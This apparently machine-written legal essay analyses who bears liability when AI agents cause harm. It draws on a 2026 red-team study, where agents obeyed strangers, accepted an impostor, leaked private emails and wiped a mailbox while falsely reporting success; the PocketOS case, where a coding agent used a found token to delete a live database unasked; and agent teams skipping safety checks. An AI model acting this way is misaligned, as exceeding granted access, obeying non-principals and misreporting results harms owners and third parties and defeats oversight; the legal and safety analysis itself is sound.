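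Section 8 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability lists two factors for this comparison. The first is the nature of each party's risky conduct, including whether the party knew of the risk, was indifferent to it, or intended the harm. The second is how strongly that conduct is connected to the harm. The delivery firm's share would grow if it knew that outsiders could order deletions and still required no approval. Marco's request is closely connected to the loss, but he may not have known that anyone could misread it. Lena's share depends on whether the agent would otherwise have asked what Marco meant. Section 8 does not assign weights to these factors, so two juries could agree on all the facts and still choose different percentages.

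### Software cannot commit a tort

Vicarious liability requires a tort by the worker. Software is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort, so a court could reach the results in the table only if it accepted something else in place of the worker's tort.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, suggest judging AI agents by the objective standards the law already applies to actors whose intentions are unknown or don't exist, such as companies. The law either attributes an intention to these actors or compares their conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Ayres and Balkin would hold the people and companies that use AI agents responsible.

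Ayres and Balkin argue that the usual reason for examining a defendant's actual state of mind is to protect human freedom. For example, an American public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, because otherwise people might be afraid to speak. Today's AI programs have no such freedom to protect. They add that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human helper with an AI agent.

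By this standard, the deletion looks careless. A competent clerk would have noticed that some of the "stale" records belonged to customers with standing orders, or asked Marco what he meant. The customer could then recover damages even if the delivery firm had chosen and supervised the agent carefully.

However, Ayres and Balkin do not always compare the AI with a human in the same job. In one of their examples, someone asks a language model to list another person's crimes and it invents some. They treat the model as a badly designed product rather than as a careless journalist, so its designers are liable if they were negligent. If courts treated the agent in the channel this way, the customer would again have to prove that a person or company had been careless, because only the comparison with a clerk makes up for the missing tort.

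Ayres and Balkin also describe a duty that fits the delivery firm and does not depend on comparing the AI to a worker. Someone who hosts an AI program for others must make it reasonably safe for ordinary use if a reasonable person would know that it may cause harm. When several companies build and supply a system, each company's duty depends on its role. This helps identify who may be liable, but it does not divide the loss among them.

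The Supreme Court's 2012 judgment offers some support for extending vicarious liability. It gives five reasons for making employers pay: they are more likely to have money or insurance, the employee acts on their behalf, the activity is part of their business, they created the risk by employing someone to do it, and they have some control. All five could apply to the delivery firm and its agent, and none requires the worker to have a mind. But the court distinguished these policy reasons from the legal criteria a claimant must satisfy, which require a person to have committed a tort. The policy reasons alone don't remove that requirement, so judges or legislators would have to change it.

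They could do so without making AI a legal person. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) separate an AI system's legal status from the question of who answers for its conduct. They propose factors for deciding when the law should treat that conduct as intentional for a particular purpose.

### Does agency law fit AI agents at all?

In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues think that the comparison with human legal agents fails much earlier. American agency law assumes a relationship between one principal and one legal agent. But an AI agent's behaviour depends on the companies that train, host and adapt the model as well as on its user, who can't see or change most of what those companies have done. Cheong and colleagues also argue that AI agents cannot fulfil the main duties of a legal agent.

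*Loyalty* means acting only in the principal's interest. Cheong and colleagues cite a study of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. They also argue that an AI agent can serve outsiders because it processes everything it reads the same way and can't reliably tell whose instructions count. *Obedience* fails for the same reason, and agents also overlook legitimate instructions, especially in long tasks. *Disclosure* requires a legal agent to report facts the principal would want to know, but a model's written reasoning may not match how it reached its decision, and an agent can't reliably predict what a task will cost. In one study, the amount of text a model processed for the same coding task varied up to thirtyfold between runs.

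Some of this evidence concerns the performance of particular models and may soon be out of date, as Cheong and colleagues acknowledge. Software outside the model can also solve part of the problem. Mattermost's server, for example, checks who is approving an action, so the model doesn't have to.

More importantly, an agent owes loyalty, obedience and disclosure to its principal. The customer that lost $120,000 was not the principal, so its claim does not depend on those duties. These objections matter more if the wholesaler complains that the agent worked against its interests. Viasystems also shows that having several controllers does not rule out liability to outsiders.

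Cheong and colleagues' argument about the duty of *care* is a bigger problem for Ayres and Balkin. Courts know what to expect of a careful surgeon or broker from licensing exams, professional codes and earlier malpractice cases. Cheong and colleagues point out that AI agents have no comparable standards, and that benchmark scores don't provide them. A court could still judge an agent that tidies a database against a human clerk. It would have more trouble judging an agent that does something no human could, such as checking millions of records within minutes.

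Cheong and colleagues also object that liability can't deter an AI agent, which has no money or reputation to lose. This is true, but vicarious liability falls on the employer, and Rix thought it encouraged employers to control the risk. Their stronger objection is that the limits of vicarious liability don't fit AI. For instance, courts ask whether an employee was acting for personal reasons, which an AI agent doesn't have. Without some other limit, a deployer might have to pay for everything its agent does.

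Cheong and colleagues keep the existing doctrine's idea that whoever can best manage a risk should be liable for it. They suggest that statutes give each company in the supply chain separate duties, as American law already does for investment advisers, broker-dealers and custodians. Where a victim can't prove which company's decision caused the harm, they would consider strict liability for certain kinds of harm, or a presumption against the company that controls the evidence. In the example, the delivery firm hosts the channel and knows its settings, so under such a presumption it would have to show that a confirmation gate would not have prevented the deletion. The customer would not have to prove why the agent misread "stale".

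## Agents that obeyed people other than their owner: the Agents of Chaos experiment

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks testing six AI agents, often by trying to make them misbehave. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what the agents did when people other than their owners gave them instructions.

All six agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging channels, long-term memory and other tools. Four of them, including two called Ash and Jarvis, used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine and used email and Discord group chats. The researchers put no limits on the commands the agents could run and let them rewrite their own instruction files.

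Each agent had an *owner*, who set it up and could change its permissions. The owner was therefore both credential holder and deployer, roles that different parties in a company often hold. Everyone else was a *non-owner*, who could message the agent but had no administrative rights.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to know whether certain failures can happen, and one example is enough to show that they can. They did not estimate how often these failures happen. They also did not record every unsuccessful attack, so nobody can work out a failure rate from their eleven main cases.

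### A mailbox wiped to protect a secret

Natalie, one of the researchers, asked Ash, an agent belonging to her colleague Chris, to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed, but then revealed in a public channel that the secret existed. Natalie asked it to delete the email containing the password, but its mail setup was incomplete and it had no tool for deleting emails. Ash eventually offered to reset the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. Natalie approved, and Ash went ahead after asking her again and getting a second approval.

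The reset wiped the mail program on Ash's machine, so Ash lost access to its mail, but it did not remove the secret. Ash reported success, but Chris found the email still in the mailbox on the mail company's website. He then had to reinstall the mail program by hand, and it had taken a long time to set up originally.

Ash asked Natalie to approve the destruction of something that belonged to Chris. She had nothing to lose, and Ash never asked Chris. Mattermost also has the person who starts a task approve it, but there the tool normally runs with that person's own login.

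### Other requests from non-owners

Aditya, another researcher, asked Ash for a list of recent emails and received 124 records with senders and subject lines. Most of the records were unrelated to him. When he asked for the text, Ash sent him nine emails, also unrelated to him. Another agent, Jarvis, managed the mailbox of a fictional owner, in which the researchers had planted private data. Jarvis refused to give a non-owner the owner's social security number, but when asked for the whole email, it sent the number along with a bank account and medical details.

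Doug and Mira ran on a different developer's model, and they too did most of what Natalie asked, such as listing, creating and transferring files. In these cases the agents were confused deputies, because they used their access on behalf of someone who lacked it. Outside the laboratory, this would harm both the owner and people who had written to the owner but never dealt with the agent.

In another case, a non-owner posed as Chris. Ash refused to cooperate at first because the account's permanent ID did not match. On a later attempt, it accepted the false identity, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, changed its name and gave the impostor administrative access. After the two weeks ended, Natalie also posed as Chris and had Ash email its contacts a fabricated accusation against a named person. A real target could have had a defamation claim, and the emails would have led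 first to Chris's agent, not to Natalie.

Chris had said and done nothing to authorise any of this, so a human assistant in the agent's place would have had no actual authority under agency law. That does not settle whether Chris was careless. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent account ID into the agent's instructions, which would partly solve the problem on Discord but is harder for an agent that works across many programs.

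### What the agents refused

Ash refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even after Natalie assured it that the exercise was harmless. An agent that was asked to spread malicious instructions to other agents also refused. Jarvis would not alter a bank account number in stored emails, although it was technically able to.

A researcher claimed to be Andy, the owner of the agents Doug and Mira, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. Both agents rejected the claim. They were right, but they checked it by messaging Andy's Discord account, one of the accounts supposedly taken over, so the check would have failed if the story had been true.

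When Natalie asked both agents to move a file, Doug refused and Mira did it, even though they had the same owner and ran on the same model. Doug later warned Mira about such requests, and Mira announced that it would stop complying, but the researchers found no lasting record of the new policy in Mira's memory files. It is risky for an owner to rely on refusals when agents behave this inconsistently, because someone who had tested only Doug could have concluded that the setup was safe.

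### Dividing responsibility for the lost mailbox

Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault in the email case. They name the non-owner, the agent, the owner, the framework's developers and the model's developer as candidates, but do not choose among them. They note that psychologists study how people assign blame, philosophers study how people should assign it, and lawyers study how a legal system settles fault. They think that under current designs, responsibility can be neither clearly attributed nor enforced.

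That seems too pessimistic for this case. The researchers logged the whole exchange, so proof is hardly a problem, and only the problem of principle remains. The researchers had agreed to attacks like this, so nobody has a real claim. But suppose Chris ran a small business and lost $10,000 in orders while his mail was down.

Natalie, the requester, twice approved a step that Ash had described as drastic, on a system that was not hers. But she only wanted her own secret removed, and she might not have known what else depended on the mailbox. Her share of responsibility should still be larger than Lee's in the architecture example, because she knew she was instructing an agent and which action she was approving, while Lee could say that the note was meant for human colleagues.

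Chris, the owner, gave Ash the power to wipe its own mail setup and let other people instruct it without his approval. He probably could have stopped the deletion if Ash had been required to ask him before deleting anything important. In another case, Ash had spent over an hour promising an upset researcher that it would leave the Discord server, and a single message from Chris made it stay. Because Chris is also the victim, he could recover at most $4,000 from the others if a court put 60 percent of the fault on him.

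Shapira and colleagues write that OpenClaw's developers gave the agent unrestricted use of the command line. But in describing their setup, they say they chose this access themselves instead of keeping OpenClaw's default settings. Most of that fault therefore lies on the owner's side. OpenClaw's developers could still be criticized because their program identifies the owner to the model but gives it no way to verify this.

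Moonshot AI trained the model that wiped a mail program instead of suggesting that Natalie change her password. But Moonshot could not have known whose mailbox was at stake, and the agents on Anthropic's model also obeyed non-owners. A weakness shared by several developers' models is easier for a deployer to foresee. A court might also ask why developers had not fixed it, but the experiment provides no evidence of how a model better trained at reasonable cost would have behaved.

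Ash proposed the reset, carried it out and misreported the result. A human assistant who did this would deserve much of the blame. But Ash has no legal responsibility, and Shapira and colleagues use "responsibility" only for people and institutions. Ash's mistakes therefore matter as evidence that somebody built it badly or gave it too much power. On these facts, the owner should probably bear the most responsibility and Natalie a substantial part. The developer and the people who wrote the framework should probably bear little or none.

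### Software meant for one user

OpenClaw's security advice is that its agents are not for use by several people, and that owners should not let untrusted people reach them through channels such as Discord. Shapira and colleagues did not follow this advice. They left this out of the setup section in their first version, but they acknowledge it in the revised version and call their system "homebrewed". A defender of OpenClaw could argue that the experiment shows what happens when people misuse a personal tool.

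The reply does shift much of the responsibility to whoever opened the agent to a group. A deployer who read the warning and removed the default limits can hardly claim that they couldn't foresee a stranger giving the agent instructions. Having known the risk could also increase the deployer's share of the responsibility.

The warning does not completely clear the framework's developers. It shows that they foresaw group use, and a court could ask whether they should have made the program ignore unknown accounts instead of relying on owners to read the advice. Also, an agent that reads email never really has only one user, because anyone who knows its address can send it messages. Ash would still have received Natalie's emails if its owner had kept it off Discord.

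Companies that sell agents for shared channels cannot use this defence, since they invite several people to instruct the same agent. But their products may be safer. Mattermost, for example, uses software outside the model to check who is approving an action, so changing a display name should not be enough to pass the check.

### How developers rank people's instructions

Shapira and colleagues report that their agents tended to satisfy whoever was speaking most urgently, recently or coercively. Model developers try to prevent this by training models to rank instructions by their source. OpenAI calls its ranking the *chain of command* and publishes it in its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, which it updated on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their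 applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. By "developers" OpenAI means companies that build products on its models, or system providers.

For example, if a system provider has told an office agent never to send files outside the company, the agent should refuse a user's request to send one. If the provider has said nothing about sending files outside, the agent should follow the user's request unless it crosses one of OpenAI's own boundaries.

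Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the ranking essentially unchanged. Instructions at the highest level, called *root*, can come only from the Spec itself. Principles at user level rank lower, and a user can explicitly override them. OpenAI has moved one principle, on controlling and communicating the side effects of an action, from root to user level. Mowshowitz regrets the move but also relays an AI model's assessment that it changes nothing in practice.

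Ash ran on another company's model, so OpenAI's rules did not apply to it, but the email case shows why a rule's level matters. Chris lost his mail setup as a side effect of Natalie's request. If Natalie counts as a user, she might be able to waive a protection meant mainly for Chris.

It is not clear that she counts as one. The three levels alone do not distinguish her from Chris, because both write ordinary chat messages. The updated Spec also treats manipulation by third parties and harmful instructions from users as different risks, and a non-owner in a group chat could be either a third party or a user. The system provider or the deployer will usually have to tell the model who is who.

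OpenAI does not want its models to settle such conflicts entirely by themselves. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the Spec warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants, because that would substitute the model's judgment for the person's. But OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also calls for good judgment where instructions don't address a situation. In those cases, the developer's training largely determines whom the agent obeys.

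This makes the developer a party to the outcome. It has never heard of Chris or Natalie, but it decided in advance how the model should rank their instructions. Ranking instructions is a form of control over how an agent works, the kind of control that mattered in *Mersey Docks*. Quinn, another agent in the experiment that used Kimi K2.5, is a cruder example. When a researcher asked about the jailing of the Hong Kong media owner Jimmy Lai, Quinn's answer broke off with "unknown error". Restrictions from Moonshot AI's side overrode the researcher's legitimate request.

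A developer can be a party to the outcome without being liable for it, and the deployer usually knows far more about the people involved. A published ranking mainly helps a claimant by providing a standard, because if a model obeys a stranger against its developer's rules, the claimant can argue that the product fell short of what the developer had described. OpenAI has partly protected itself against that argument by stating that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). Other developers now publish similar documents, but *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) finds little independent guidance on how to write them, so a court would have no settled industry standard to apply.

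### When a team of agents shares the work

Even a perfect ranking of people would not ensure that somebody checks the result. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied how teams of agents neglect safety problems that a single agent would deal with. In one task, agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but no program could do both. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

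With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Teams tested the finished software less often, noticed harm to patients less often and, when they did notice it, were less likely to try to fix it. Across models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap.

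Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having the agents review each other's work. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked for three of the five models. The most reliable remedy was to name a safety lead and have the manager share a written safety specification with the whole team.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. In a second task, building a news recommender, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for just one model. The agents also shared a goal, so the experiments don't show what a safety lead would do if two people gave it conflicting orders.

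The deployer decides whether to appoint one of its agents as safety lead, though that agent cannot pay damages. If a company lets a team of agents do dangerous work and gives none of them the job of checking the work as a whole, a victim can now cite published evidence that harm could foreseeably go unnoticed.

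## A deleted database and Amazon v. Perplexity: what holding the credential settles

The agents in Shapira and colleagues' experiment did damage because strangers asked them to. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent used one of a company's own access tokens to delete its live database, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. If responsibility rested solely with the credential's holder, the company would bear the whole loss.

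The company was PocketOS, which sells software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Crane, wrote the fullest account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a little over 30 hours after the deletion. Crane is not a neutral witness, because PocketOS had already contacted lawyers by then and the post blames two of the company's suppliers.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

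PocketOS used a coding tool called Cursor, whose agent was running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and kept its data with a hosting provider called Railway. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into credentials that didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, a storage disk at Railway. It needed a Railway token to do that, so it looked for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task.

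Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. But Railway did not offer tokens with limited powers, so this one could do anything Railway's programming interface allowed, including deleting volumes. Crane says that PocketOS didn't know this and that Railway gave no warning when it issued the token. He also says that Railway's users had been asking for limited tokens for years. That counts against Railway, but it also suggests that PocketOS could have found out what the token could do.

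The agent sent a single command to delete the volume that held the live data. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. Railway stored a volume's backups inside the same volume, so they were deleted too. Its documentation did say that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database but were still in the payment system, which kept charging them.

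Crane wrote all this before anyone knew whether the data would be recovered. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that it was, and Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* adds that Railway restored it from off-site disaster backups. The recovery makes a large difference to any claim for damages, because the rental firms lost some days of normal business and a lot of working time, but apparently not three months of records.

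### What the parties said afterwards

Crane complained to Railway in public within ten minutes. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that Railway had "evals" for it, meaning tests of how AI systems behave. On Crane's account, though, Railway had built its software to let any valid token delete any volume, and the token used here was valid.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and should have asked first. Crane calls this a confession. The Verge advises readers to be skeptical of such details because they come from the chatbot itself. IMDA's group had the same doubt about agents' written reasoning.

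The agent also said that it had broken a rule against destructive commands, but the rule it quoted covers commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so a supplier could point out in its defense that the rule did not literally forbid what the agent did. If the supplier wrote the rule, it would have to explain why the rule was so narrow.

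Crane blames Cursor and Railway and leaves the question of the model developer's responsibility for a later post. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* partly blames the loss on PocketOS's decision to give an agent access to its live system. Crane describes no such decision, only a token whose powers PocketOS had misunderstood. The difference matters for negligence, because someone who knowingly hands over a powerful credential has taken a known risk, while someone who leaves one accessible in the belief that its powers are limited has made a mistake that may or may not be careless.

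| Party | Contribution to the loss | Changes it could have made |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS (credential holder and deployer) | Left a working token where the agent could read it; relied on backups stored with the original | Keep tokens out of the agent's reach; keep a second backup elsewhere |
| Railway (hosting provider) | Gave every token full powers; deleted at once, without confirmation; stored backups in the same volume | Limit tokens; delay deletions; store backups separately |
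| Cursor (system provider) | Let its agent use a token it had found and send the command | Require a person's approval for commands to outside systems |
| Anthropic (developer) | Trained a model that guessed instead of asking | Train models to stop when a task seems to need a credential nobody gave them |

### Who could have prevented the loss most cheaply?

A confirmation step might not have prevented the deletion, because an agent that can send a deletion command can often answer "are you sure?" as well. Crane therefore asks for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to a person. Limited tokens would also have prevented this deletion. But the most robust single change is probably a delay, during which Railway would keep the data and the customer could cancel. A delay works whether the command comes from an agent, a tired engineer or a thief. Railway added one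 after the incident, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

In the economic analysis of law, the party that could have avoided a loss at the lowest cost is the *cheapest cost avoider*, a term that goes back to the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. The argument for charging the loss to this party is that it will then take a precaution whenever the precaution costs less than the losses it prevents. A related test for negligence comes from a 1947 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand. A party is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost *B* is lower than the probability of the loss, *P*, multiplied by its size, *L*:

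*B* < *P* × *L*

Invented figures can illustrate the two ideas. A hosting provider has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of losing its database in this way. Each loss costs $200,000, so the customers together lose an average of $200,000 a year. A deletion delay would cost the provider $50,000 a year and prevent all of these losses. By Hand's test, the provider is careless if it doesn't introduce one.

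Each customer could instead keep its own backup elsewhere for $500 a year. But a single customer's expected loss is $20 a year, so going without the backup isn't careless. If all 10,000 customers bought one, they would spend $5 million a year to avoid $200,000 in expected losses, so the provider is the cheapest cost avoider.

Unlike the average customer, though, PocketOS let an agent run commands where the agent could also find a working token. If this raised its risk to 1 in 200 per year, its expected loss would be $1,000 a year, and going without a $500 backup would be careless. So a party can fail Hand's test even if someone else could have prevented the loss more cheaply.

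Assigning the loss this way has a practical advantage when an AI agent is involved, because the rental firms would only have to show that the deletion happened and that a cheap precaution at Railway would have made it harmless. They would not have to prove why the model guessed, or whether the fault lay in its training or in Cursor's instructions.

It also has weaknesses. Once everyone knows how an accident happened, the precaution that would have stopped it looks easy and obvious, but the provider had to choose beforehand among hundreds of possible precautions. A delay also has drawbacks, for instance for a customer that wants personal data erased immediately. And if the provider always paid for everything, customers would have less reason to store their tokens carefully. Comparative fault avoids this last problem, because a careless customer still bears part of its own loss.

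Awareness of a risk is separate from the ability to prevent the loss, and under the factors in the American Law Institute's restatement it is a reason for a larger share of responsibility. Here the facts count against Railway. It had designed the tokens, it knew where the backups were, and, Crane says, it was advertising a service for connecting AI agents to its platform the day before the deletion. It could hardly say that it did not expect agents to send it commands. American courts generally don't let a claimant use a later repair, such as the delay Railway added, to prove earlier negligence, though they may admit it to show that the repair was feasible if the defendant denies that.

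Railway should therefore probably bear the largest share of the loss, and PocketOS a substantial one. But the hosting contract could change who pays, since such contracts often cap the provider's liability. The rental firms' contracts are with PocketOS, so they would normally claim from it first, and PocketOS would then have to recover what it could from its suppliers.

Cursor's share of the responsibility is harder to judge. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation advertising "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from damaging live systems, and reports that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a serious bug in a mode meant to restrict what the agent could do. A court could find that Cursor had promised a protection it knew was unreliable. But Crane does not say whether PocketOS had required the agent to get approval before running commands. If PocketOS had turned approval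 off, it would bear much of Cursor's share.

Anthropic's responsibility is the hardest to judge. A model that never used a credential nobody had given it would have prevented this loss and similar ones at every other host. But no developer can yet guarantee that behavior, and a court would need evidence that better training was available at a reasonable cost. Crane makes the related point that a model can read written rules and still fail to follow them. Railway and Cursor could have enforced a limit in ordinary software.

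### Amazon's objection to a customer's agent

PocketOS held the credential and did not want the deletion. In Amazon v. Perplexity, the credential holders wanted what the agent did, but Amazon, which owned the computer system, objected.

The AI start-up Perplexity released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Comet has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon from inside a customer's account. Judge Smith (2026) describes how it works in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*. When the customer asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser on the customer's computer communicates with Amazon.

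Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Its main complaint was that the Assistant did not identify itself. A browser sends every website a short label called a *user-agent string*, and Perplexity chose not to use it to announce that an agent was at work. If it had, Amazon could have recognised the Assistant and blocked it. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded it. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the label to get past Amazon's block.

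According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall*, Perplexity answered that an agent inherits its user's permissions. On this view, a customer who may buy a kettle on Amazon may also send software to buy it. Amazon replied that businesses that buy on other people's behalf, such as delivery apps and travel agencies, identify themselves and accept a refusal.

### Whose permission the anti-hacking law requires

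Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian statute. The CFAA is primarily a criminal law, but it also lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity

1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do,
3. and so obtained information
4. from a protected computer, which includes any computer used in interstate commerce,
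5. causing losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, which barred the Assistant from customers' accounts until the court could decide the case. She had called it a close decision. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), an account by the law firm Cooley, identifies a central question in the case as whether the customer's consent is enough or the site's owner must agree too. As for the $5,000, Amazon's staff had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet.

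Chesney had a supporting precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Facebook's users had let another company, Power, send messages through their accounts. Facebook told Power to stop, and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held Power liable for continuing. The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and walks into the bank with a shotgun. The friend can allow someone to open the box, but the bank decides who may enter.

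By this reasoning, the agent needs permission from both the customer and Amazon. The customer's permission covers the purchase, the money and the private data in the account, and only Amazon can permit access to its computers. Perplexity had the customer's permission but, after Amazon's warnings, clearly did not have Amazon's.

### The appeal: who "accessed" Amazon?

Perplexity appealed, arguing in its brief that the injunction would let internet platforms use criminal law to block competing technology that their own users choose to install (PPC Land, *Perplexity fights back*, 2026). It also disputed that it had entered Amazon's computers at all, a question the court had to settle before asking whether anyone had authorised the entry.

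Perplexity said that it had not, because none of its computers had contacted Amazon's. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details at checkout without making Apple the shopper. Amazon answered that Perplexity's servers decided what to do next, which Safari doesn't do, and that Perplexity itself had said the Assistant behaves "like an efficient human shopper". According to a news report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the June 2026 hearing that the customer might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter. He also remarked that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy.

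On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity and lifted the injunction. Smith, writing for the court, reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and that the Assistant is a tool, so someone else must be accessing the computer. Smith took accessing a computer to mean gaining entry to it. On that reading, the customer enters Amazon's servers with the Assistant's help. Perplexity receives screenshots and may send instructions, but Smith concluded that this alone does not amount to entering the servers.

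Two other reasons supported this reading. Courts must resolve real ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. And if Perplexity were guilty of hacking, the customers who helped it get in might be accomplices. Smith doubted that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with an AI browser.

*Power Ventures* did not prevent the new ruling, because the court in that case had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had discussed only authorisation. The new ruling decides who accessed Amazon but leaves open whether the customer's permission would have been enough.

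EFF, a digital rights group whose technical description Smith quotes, welcomed the result, arguing that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, had already called the district court's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to AI agents.

The decision is a persuasive reading of a law against break-ins, but a much less useful guide to responsibility, because so much depends on the route the data takes. If Perplexity ran the same browser on its own servers, it could buy the same kettle for the same customer, but Perplexity's computers would be contacting Amazon's. Retail Insight Network reports Amazon's allegation that an earlier Perplexity tool, "Buy with Pro", placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed itself. If that is true, it would be hard to say that only the customer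 had entered Amazon's systems.

The division of labour is also similar to that in *Mersey Docks*, where the party that controlled how the work was done had to pay. The customer tells the Assistant what to buy, and Perplexity's servers work out how to buy it. The Ninth Circuit's ruling does not prevent a court from reasoning the same way if the Assistant orders 100 kettles. Smith states that the court did not decide whether Perplexity can avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, "including tort claims". He also leaves open whether different evidence might show that Perplexity controls the Assistant so closely that Perplexity does gain entry.

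### From hacking to breach of contract

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September 2026, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The injunction remains lifted, and the case has gone back to the district court.

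Amazon filed an amended complaint there on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal because the August ruling was limited to the evidence then before the court, which included the undisputed point that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. If Amazon could disprove that, the question of access would be open again.

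Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, from its store. Muse's users saw a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin observes that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law. The Ninth Circuit had itself noted that its decision did not affect Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the ruling could protect AI developers, but that protection applies only to claims under the two computer statutes.

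The change of strategy puts the credential holder in an awkward position, because the customer agreed to Amazon's terms and so is the one who breaks them by sending an agent. Amazon can close the customer's account, but it may need a separate legal theory against the AI company, for example that the company knowingly induced customers to break their contracts. Yet the customer probably doesn't know what label the browser sends, and Perplexity could change that label for all its users at little cost. If Amazon suffers a loss because it could not recognise the agent, Perplexity should bear it under the cheapest-cost-avoider argument.

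So far, however, Amazon has shown little loss beyond the cost of its own countermeasures. It argued that the Assistant created security risks and might damage customers' goodwill by missing the best price or delivery option. The Ninth Circuit found the evidence for both claims weak. Customers had chosen to use the Assistant, so they might not blame Amazon for a poor purchase.

### What a working credential proves

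A working credential shows that access was technically possible. It doesn't show that the holder intended the act or had the right to authorise it, or that the system's owner agreed to it. The table compares the two cases with the shared-channel example, in which the agent used Priya's token to delete a wholesaler's customer records at Marco's request.

| Question | PocketOS | A customer shopping with Comet | Priya's token |
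|---|---|---|---|
| Did the credential work? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the holder intend the act? | No | Yes | No |
| Could the holder authorise it? | Yes, as far as its own data went | Yes for the purchase; the parties dispute whether the customer could also let in the agent | Only if the wholesaler allowed her to delete customer records |
| Did the system's owner agree? | Railway accepted every command that came with a valid token | No, Amazon had repeatedly objected | No, the agent never asked the wholesaler |

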